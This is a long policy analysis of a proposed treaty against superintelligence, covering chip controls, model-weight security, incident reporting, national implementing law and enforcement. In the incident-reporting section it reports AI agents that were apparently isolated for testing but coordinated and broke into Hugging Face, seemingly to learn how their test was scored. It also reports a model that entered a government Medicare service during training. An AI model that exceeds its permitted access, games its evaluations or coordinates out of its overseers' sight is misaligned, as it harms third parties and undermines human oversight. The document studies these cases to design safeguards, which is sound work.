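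Controls aimed at a rival are a poor basis for preventing superintelligence everywhere, because they leave the leading country free to build it and encourage the other to catch up, though they make sense for a government that mainly wants to win. It seems more promising for the United States to gradually allow more chip sales as China admits inspectors to the sites that receive the chips. The H200 rule already has some useful parts, including independent testing and a cap on volume, but China would see them as American controls unless a joint body ran them.

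### The objection that the draft creates two classes

Article I of the MIRI draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. One objection is that this divides countries into those allowed to have advanced computing and those that are not, much as the NPT separates recognised nuclear-weapon states from the rest.

The comparison is only partly fair. No country can now become a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but any country willing to accept inspections could presumably join the AI agreement. However, joining would not make a country equal to the United States and China, because either could block it from buying equipment for an AI chip factory even after it had followed every rule for ten years.

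The United States tried its own classification of countries in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access to American chips and gave countries under arms embargoes none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps on computing power. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. By then, three of those four countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration. A country's class depended on US policy, which changed within two years. The MIRI draft's system would be less arbitrary if it published criteria for buying equipment and gave reasons for each refusal.

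The MIRI draft is less strict toward non-members than Article I suggests, because they could still rent chips at monitored data centres in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention that members could withdraw this access too, along with access to AI models online. Guaranteeing non-members this access for ordinary uses would answer much of the objection, since their hospitals and universities could keep using AI while inspectors monitored the chips.

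## Preventing theft and reporting incidents

Export controls cannot stop someone from stealing a model, and they give no warning when a model causes harm abroad. Nuclear law has one convention on theft and another on accidents. AI has no equivalent of either, although the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warnings.

### How nuclear law guards against theft

Governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979, and it took effect in 1987. Members must protect civilian nuclear material while it travels between countries, make stealing it a serious crime, and either prosecute suspected thieves or extradite them. A government whose material is stolen must inform the other countries concerned as soon as possible.

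The required protection depends on how dangerous the material is. The top category starts at 2 kg of fresh plutonium. If a shipment of that size stops on the way, guards in close contact with a response force must watch it, and only people vetted by the authorities may go near it. For 100 g of plutonium, a storage area with controlled access is enough.

The original Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material did not require countries to protect material that stayed within their borders. A 2005 amendment required them to protect material in domestic use, storage and transport, as well as nuclear plants themselves, and to make sabotage a crime. It took effect only in 2016, because two-thirds of the members had to ratify it first. An AI agreement that began with transfers between countries might take as long to cover domestic sites, which are more important.

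Neither text covers military material. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores uranium for weapons. They painted slogans on the storage building before a guard stopped them. Y-12 had strict security rules, but nobody had made sure they worked. The IAEA has no right under the convention to check a country's guards and fences, and sends advisers only when a government invites them. An AI agreement should cover military laboratories and require independent teams to test each site by trying to break in.

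### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sets out five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attacker the defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
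| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a dishonest employee | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the same hackers | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

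A model close to superintelligence would need SL5, because governments would be the most likely thieves. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need at least five years and help from national security agencies to reach that level. In the meantime, they recommended keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access.

The security that developers describe is well below SL5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3, with a weaker promise about employees. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends that the industry adopt SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it, but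 does not state that Google has reached either level. Outsiders cannot easily check developers' statements about their security, because publishing detailed defences would help thieves.

RAND designed its security levels to stop people from breaking in. An AI site must also stop a model from getting out, which defences against intruders may not do. An agreement would need a second set of tests, in which the attacker is a capable model running inside the site.

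### What a protection agreement would require

For **weights**, the agreement could copy the nuclear convention's categories and set stricter rules for more capable models. One useful rule would limit how fast data can leave the systems that store them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy it in just over two hours. With a limit of one megabit a second, copying would take:

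8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days

The limit would give guards time to notice a theft, though a thief could shorten that time by compressing the file. It would work better for stored copies than for a busy chatbot service, which has to send a lot of data to its users. The agreement would also have to say which models a developer may publish, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

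**Data centres** would need controlled entrances, checks on new equipment and protection against sabotage. Sabotage matters more for AI than hardware theft, because a government that fears losing the race might prefer quietly damaging a rival's data centre to bombing it.

Staff with access to weights would need background checks, and no one should be able to copy a full set of weights alone. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with uploading hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at the office when he was in China. A rule that covered only weights would not protect files like the ones he was accused of taking.

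The oversight body's files would include the location of every large cluster and the results of its inspections, so thieves might target the body instead of the sites it inspects. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with hacking equipment in the boot of their car. The body would therefore need to meet the security standards it set for others. It could also leave sensitive records at the inspected site, sealed by both sides, and keep only its conclusions.

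High security is expensive, and large companies could afford it more easily than universities or small firms. A government might also cite security rules to keep inspectors out. The agreement should exempt less capable models and state that no security rule overrides the inspectors' right of entry.

### Hotlines and accident warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct link in August 1963. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave leaders time to translate a message and think before they replied. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving US carriers were going to help the ship.

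Neither side had to use the hotline. A 1971 agreement then required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

The wider duty to report civilian accidents followed Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later its radiation set off alarms at a power plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect that October.

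Under this convention, a state must give notice when an accident has released, or will probably release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily. Under a separate seven-level scale for rating nuclear events, participating countries are asked to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

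A state's first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and the state adds details as they become available. The same approach would work for AI incidents.

| What a nuclear notice contains | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location | Time, type of incident and the systems affected |
| The facility or activity involved | The developer, the model and whether the incident happened in training, testing or public use |
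| Known or assumed cause, and likely development | Known or suspected cause, and whether the model is still running |
| Size and characteristics of the release | What the model copied, changed or damaged, and whether weights have left the site |
| Weather and radiation measurements | Signs that would help others find the same activity on their networks |
| Protective measures | What the developer has shut down, and what others should do |

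An AI intrusion is harder to attribute than a nuclear accident like Chernobyl, whose radiation Sweden could detect whether or not Moscow admitted anything. Victims of an intrusion can often see that someone has broken in, but not whose model did it or whether a government ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the ..." that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

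### The US–China incident channel

A 2024 article in Lawfare argued for a US–China AI hotline because prevention would sometimes fail. The US government took up the idea two years later, when Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents, start a regular dialogue on the technology, and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

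The agreement leaves out most of what a duty officer would need to know. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what notice each side would give. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, two gaps listed in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

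The Shenzhen summit of 19 November did not visibly fill these gaps. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for closer coordination on AI risks and mentions an action plan for the overall relationship, but does not mention the incident channel. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, just after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account. Neither government has announced that the channel is working. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

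*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contains the most detailed public design for such a channel. It proposes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The State Department and the US government's AI testing centre could run the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. The two sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel in use.

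There are good reasons to want a new channel between the US and China. Calls on the existing line between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. A civilian channel might survive a quarrel better, but under a voluntary arrangement either side could still ignore it.

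Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would keep trivial faults out of the channel. However, it might also leave out a theft of weights, one of their examples of what the channel is for, because a theft might endanger nobody for months. They would also exclude hostile acts attributed to a state, but investigators may need days to work out who was responsible, which is when the channel would be most useful.

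The International Health Regulations handle a similar problem, since nobody can list every future disease. They ask governments four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment. An AI version could ask these questions:

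- Did an AI system act outside its operator's limits, or might someone have stolen its weights?
- Did it enter or damage a system that belongs to someone else?
- Could the effects reach another country?
- Could another government mistake the event for a deliberate attack?

### The Hugging Face attack under a 24-hour rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for users around the world. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The answers to the first two questions above are clearly yes, so the attack would have required a notice. Under Karson and Koh's definition, officials could have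 argued that it did not need a large-scale response.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published reports | The public, in detail |

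The effect of a 24-hour rule depends on when the clock starts. If it started with the attack, the deadline would have been 12 July, when OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. If it started when OpenAI found out, the company would have had to notify the US government by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The oversight body could then have told other countries the suspected source 36 days before the detailed reports came out. The rule would not have prevented the break-in or helped OpenAI discover it.

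Requiring victims to report attacks would have worked sooner. Even if Hugging Face had noticed the attack only on the day of its disclosure, its report would have been due by 17 July. The oversight body could then have asked every frontier developer to check whether its agents were involved. OpenAI might have discovered its agents' involvement up to three days earlier, while they were still uncontained.

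The first notice would have had to leave many fields blank. Nobody could have known on 17 July that the agents were interested in their test scores, and anyone guessing might have blamed a criminal group or a foreign government. The form should let the sender mark the cause as unknown and send corrections later.

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen records about individual patients. EconoTimes doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the intrusion or when it told Australia. Any incident notice should include both dates, because they show whether a company was slow to detect a problem or slow to report it.

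A deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Developers should therefore have to review, perhaps weekly, the records of any training or testing run that could reach the internet. If such a review had caught the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have known by 8 July. Weekly reviews would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI took about a week anyway. For its most capable agents, a developer would need automatic alarms and staff on duty to respond to them.

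### False alarms, concealment and exposed weaknesses

A low reporting threshold would produce many false alarms. Suppose developers see 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are serious. Reporting them all would send officials nearly three notices a day, 99% of them unimportant, and officials would probably stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would delay warnings until someone had confirmed the damage. It would help to have both a routine log for minor events and an urgent message for events that meet the threshold. A false alarm sent over a hotline could itself cause a crisis, so the sender should say how certain it is and be able to withdraw the warning without penalty.

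Security alarms have a similar drawback. If every suspected theft shut down a data centre, a rival could do a lot of damage by faking break-ins. The response should start with the systems that hold the model weights and extend to other systems only if investigators find more evidence.

Concealment is harder to deal with, because honest reporting can hurt the country that does it. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that says nothing may suffer less. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and many scientists suspected that it came from Russia's Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility.

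An AI company could hide the theft of a model more easily than the theft of a physical object, because copying a model leaves the original in place. The treaty could encourage prompt reporting by treating a notice as information rather than an admission of guilt, and by imposing heavier penalties for late or false notices. It should also accept reports from victims and employees, so that no company or government could conceal an incident on its own.

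A detailed notice of a break-in, sent before anyone has repaired the flaw, would show others how to repeat it. The first notice should describe what happened and how to limit the damage, but omit the method. After the repair, technical details could go to a small group of vetted specialists. Both nuclear conventions allow governments to share information in confidence.

When a model's weights are stolen, the thief may be one of the countries that would receive the incident report. A public notice, or one sent immediately to every member, would alert the thief that the theft had been discovered and might end the investigation. The developer should still inform its own government within 24 hours, but the government could send a sealed notice to the oversight body and delay telling other members for a fixed period, such as seven days. The government should not be allowed to delay if the stolen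 model is already in use or poses an immediate danger, because other countries would need time to protect themselves.

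## Turning the treaty into national law

A treaty binds governments, but private companies own most of the chips and train most of the models, so each government would need its own law to control those companies. For example, under a treaty with a 24-hour reporting rule, OpenAI would have had to notify the US government of the Hugging Face attack only if an American law required it.

In some countries, including the Netherlands, courts can apply parts of a treaty directly. In Britain a treaty puts no duties on companies until Parliament legislates, and the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that many treaties need an act of Congress before American courts can enforce them. Even where a treaty applies directly, a government normally needs a criminal law to set the punishment for violations.

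### The chemical weapons precedent

*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids governments to do. The member must back this ban with penal law and apply that law to its own citizens abroad. It must also help other members with their investigations and name a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to an early OPCW paper on these duties, the penalties can be either criminal or administrative. Britain chose criminal penalties, with a maximum of life imprisonment for making or using a chemical weapon.

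By July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, many members had not done all this, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| Measure | Members that reported it, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| A National Authority | 192 (all but Somalia) |
| Any implementing law | 166 |
| Penalties for citizens' acts abroad | 132 |
| A law covering all the basic requirements | 130 |
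| Inspectors' access to plants | 118 |
| The 2020 additions to the list of banned chemicals | 82 |

The figure for inspectors' access looks worse than it is, because countries without a declarable chemical plant have less need for such a law. The other figures may be too favourable, because governments report on themselves. Syria under Assad had a National Authority while it was hiding chemical weapons.

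Progress is also slow. In 2013, 107 members had laws covering all the basic requirements, and the total has since grown by about two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need another 33 years. Of the 27 members with no reported law, only nine answered the OPCW's latest questionnaire.

A national law can also weaken the treaty it implements. Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year and a half after the United States joined. The law forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad and lets companies require a warrant before inspectors enter. An AI law with similar terms might stop inspectors from having a suspicious training record analysed outside the country.

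A country can also make the mistake of copying a treaty's broad ban into its own law without considering minor cases. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. The definition of AI in the MIRI draft could cause the same problem. Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American whistleblower bill and admit that it may cover spellcheckers.

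### A duty on every state

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds all UN members, whatever treaties they have joined, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows compulsory orders. Every state must pass laws banning private groups from making, possessing or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also account for and guard related materials, police its borders, control exports and punish violators.

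The resolution followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. Malaysia, where a factory had made some of the network's centrifuge parts, passed an export control law in 2010, six years after the resolution.

A committee of the Security Council monitors what states do. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 states have submitted at least one report. Eight never have, although the first reports were due in 2004. A report may describe measures that a state only plans to take, so submitting one does not show that the state has a working system. The committee has named contacts in 156 states. It visits countries only when invited, and four invited it over the year. It approved its first guide to export controls in 2025. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that the United States stood in for the chair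 at the committee's yearly briefing in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed one.

A UN Security Council resolution on AI, similar to Resolution 1540, would be the fastest way to reach countries that refuse to join a treaty, but any permanent member could veto it. Resolution 1540 also covers only people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority. If the Council kept that definition, the ban would not cover a company training a superintelligence under a government licence.

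### What an AI law would have to contain

The OPCW gives legislators a checklist for chemical weapons laws, which includes licences for the most dangerous plants and compulsory reports from companies. An equivalent for AI would need at least these provisions:

- Licensing or registration. Anyone who owns a cluster above the treaty's size limit, or plans a training run above its threshold, must apply to a national authority first.
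- Reports on chips and training runs. Chemical companies report yearly. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* shows that Britain then has 90 days to pass on the past year's figures. AI companies would have to report before each large run, and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing.
- Inspectors' access. The law must let international inspectors into private buildings, provide quick warrants if an owner refuses, and make an order to pause training enforceable in court.
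- Protection for whistleblowers. An employee must be free to go straight to the oversight body.
- Penalties. Fines must exceed what a company could gain by cheating, and officials need the power to switch off the chips at once.
- Reach abroad. The law must cover foreign subsidiaries and the customers of cloud companies.

The last item needs broader wording than the chemical treaty uses. Article VII extends a member's penal law to acts committed abroad by "natural persons" (human beings) who hold its nationality. If an American AI company set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, a clause like Article VII would oblige the United States to prosecute American engineers who worked there, but not their foreign colleagues or the subsidiary. An AI law should therefore make the parent company answerable for any business it controls.

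Cloud customers could also evade the limits by splitting training among companies. A customer could train a model on one company's chips to just below the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP, save it, and continue with another company. About a hundred such stages would reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Because no company would see more than 1% of the work, each would have to identify its customers and report their use to an authority that could add up the totals.

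Thresholds should also change without a new vote in every parliament. The OPCW found that some members had copied the list of banned chemicals into their laws or regulations, while others referred to the treaty's list. A law that refers to the list can follow changes automatically, but some constitutions do not allow an outside body to alter a criminal law. In those countries, parliament could let a minister adopt each change by decree. If parliament had to pass a new act every time, the 30-day emergency limits in the MIRI draft would usually expire before it passed.

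### Existing laws against that list

A government could build on several of the laws below to carry out a treaty on superintelligence, though none was written for that purpose. The last row shows the White House accord for comparison.

| Instrument | What is binding | In effect | Maximum fine | National security | Could foreign inspectors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; above 10²⁵ FLOP, also notice to the European Commission, risk testing, incident reports and security | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Leaves out AI used only for military, defence or security purposes | No; the Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts to do so |
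| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Companies may remove sensitive details from what they publish | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration, safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A state cannot regulate federal agencies | No |
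| Illinois, laws on AI in employment and therapy | No discriminatory use of AI by employers; no therapy by AI | January 2026 (employment), August 2025 (therapy) | $10,000 per breach of the therapy law; damages for workers | Not covered | No |
| China, generative AI and cybersecurity rules | Security assessment and filing for public services that can influence opinion; labels on AI content | From August 2023, with later additions | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | Services must not endanger it | No; sharing data with foreign authorities can need state approval |
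| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | About three months after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members | None | Members need not apply it to security work; defence is outside it | No; members report to a conference |
| White House accord | Nothing | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | No exemption needed, since nothing is compulsory | Only if a company hired them as its auditors |

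The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts most research and development before that point, so a company that kept a very capable model for its own use might avoid much of it. China's rules on generative AI also exclude models that are not offered to the public. This is a serious gap for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because the danger could arise before anyone releases a product.

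California comes closer to covering this case, since its largest developers must also send summaries to the state describing the risks from using their models internally. The California and New York laws both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, and put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The two Illinois laws regulate employers and therapy services and would not affect training runs of any size.

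No law in the table requires owners to register their AI chips. The closest European requirement is a separate energy rule that makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so that threshold equals roughly 700 chips, more than 40 times the 16 that the MIRI draft would leave unsupervised.

The American state fines would have little effect on a large developer. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company $600 million, which might deter it, though perhaps not if it expected to own the first superintelligence.

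Whistleblowers have some protection, but mostly when they report to their own country's authorities. California's AI law specifically protects employees who manage safety risks, so a technician who noticed an undeclared cluster might have to rely on more general laws. A 2016 US law lets employees reveal trade secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a crime. It does not mention international inspectors, and an employee who gave them the same information could be sued.

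The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among these instruments. It would not limit training, and members can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Scholefield and colleagues include it among recent international efforts on AI and note that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord with Trump. The accord describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

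On paper, some of the accord goes further than the state laws. Monitoring would begin during training, and the accord relies on a board committee, which neither California nor New York does. But each company picks its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the text sets no common method of testing. The accord has no penalty, although a company that publicly promised audits and skipped them might face a claim for deceiving its customers.

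The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The administration has shown little sign of wanting to do so. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

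Two projects begun that week could still affect a future statute. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its definition could make a treaty harder to translate into American law.

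### How national rules would collide

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell the model worldwide. It must notify the European Commission, but it doesn't have to report the run in California or New York because the run is below their threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be illegal everywhere because it is 50 times the limit. A member that relied on its existing AI law to carry out the treaty would therefore be violating the treaty.

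Rules for reporting incidents also differ. If a large company's model, trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, broke into computers in several countries, New York would require a report within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's voluntary code for developers suggests five days for a serious security breach, while Chinese rules can require a report on a major cyber incident within a few hours, or even one. A company can meet the shortest deadline, but its reports would still define the incident differently and go to authorities that may not talk to one another, and a shared form would solve most of that problem.

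Inspections would cause worse conflicts. The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft would need to see a developer's code and data. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Texas company might therefore break export law by opening its files to the Chinese inspector, but it would break the treaty if it refused. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, which would have excluded a Chinese inspector.

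A company in Shanghai would have a similar problem. China's Data Security Law forbids it to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and serious violations carry fines of up to 5 million yuan. Chinese officials might apply the same rule to an international inspectorate, or to the American on its team. The company's employees would also have to worry about the laws on espionage and state secrets.

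The EU's data protection regulation offers one possible solution. Under it, a foreign order to transfer personal data generally can't be recognised unless an international agreement supports it, and a treaty on AI could be such an agreement. The American and Chinese laws would need explicit exemptions for inspectors, limited to what the treaty lets them see. Each government would want proof that the other had passed its exemption before admitting inspectors.

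In the United States, the federal government is also in conflict with the states over AI law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. A federal law carrying out a treaty could override state laws and give companies a single set of rules. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed such a law, American developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

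## Responding to violations and withdrawal

National laws can deal with a company that breaks the rules, because the government can fine it or switch off its chips. They don't help when the government itself runs the forbidden project or protects the company running it. Other members then need an agreed procedure for responding, which in the MIRI draft ends with a military attack as the last step.

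### Who decides each step

| Step in the MIRI draft | Who decides | What can stop it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | Nothing, though the answer may be useless | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | An American or Chinese veto | No deadline for the decision, then 24 hours to admit inspectors |
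| Finding of a violation | The Executive Council | An American or Chinese veto | No deadline |
| Loss of access to chips | The technical body can pause a training run; the council can make a member give up hardware | An American or Chinese veto | No deadline |
| Sanctions | The council can call for them; each member imposes its own | A veto on the call, or members that ignore it | No deadline |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Any member can appeal to it | A veto by any of the five permanent members | No deadline |
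| Sabotage or attack | Any member, on its own judgement | Nothing beforehand | No deadline |

If the suspect is a third country, the United States and China can take the case through every step leading up to the Security Council, as long as they agree. If the suspect is one of those two, it can veto the inspection, the finding, and later any Security Council order. Other members could still impose their own sanctions, but without an official finding they would have trouble persuading anyone to join them.

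The earlier MIRI treaty has better voting rules. Its 15-member council would decide by majority, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight members could find the United States in violation. Barring the accused from voting would not work on a two-country council, because the accuser would then be the only judge. Negotiators who kept that council could instead have a panel of experts from neutral countries decide what had happened and let the council choose the response.

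Cutting off a violator's supply of new chips is the easiest penalty to agree on, but it does not stop a training run on chips already installed. Stopping the run requires switching those chips off, and inspectors can do that only at a site they supervise.

### What the draft allows a member to do alone

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a member take "protective actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that they are developing superintelligence or are about to. These actions include cyber-attacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members promise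 not to retaliate.

These are sensible limits, but the government that acts also decides whether it has met them, including whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and either the United States or China could veto a finding that the government had acted wrongly. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but the council that makes the ruling has no deadline.

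The trigger for military force is also too broad. The draft presumes that anyone over its training limits is aiming at superintelligence, so someone who spent a little over six months adapting a downloaded model on 16 H100s could in principle become a target. An air strike would be absurd in that case, and Article XII does require any action to be proportionate, but it would be safer to reserve military force for projects above a separate, much higher threshold.

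### Force against countries that never joined

Scher and colleagues would enforce the agreement against non-members too, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. If the agreement covered only its members, a halt would give the lead to whichever country refused to join. They acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they think stating it improves deterrence and allows the treaty to set limits. Their argument is reasonable, since a government needs to know which actions could provoke force in order to avoid them.

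The legal case is much weaker because a treaty creates no duties for a country that has not accepted it. A non-member that trained a huge model would not be breaking a promise. It also has not promised not to retaliate.

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837, and requires a danger so immediate that it leaves "no moment for deliberation". It would be hard to argue that a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later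 meets that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Members could not agree among themselves to set aside the Charter, because it overrides any other treaty. Scher and colleagues list precedents for protective actions, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, as these cases show, but that doesn't mean the law allows it.

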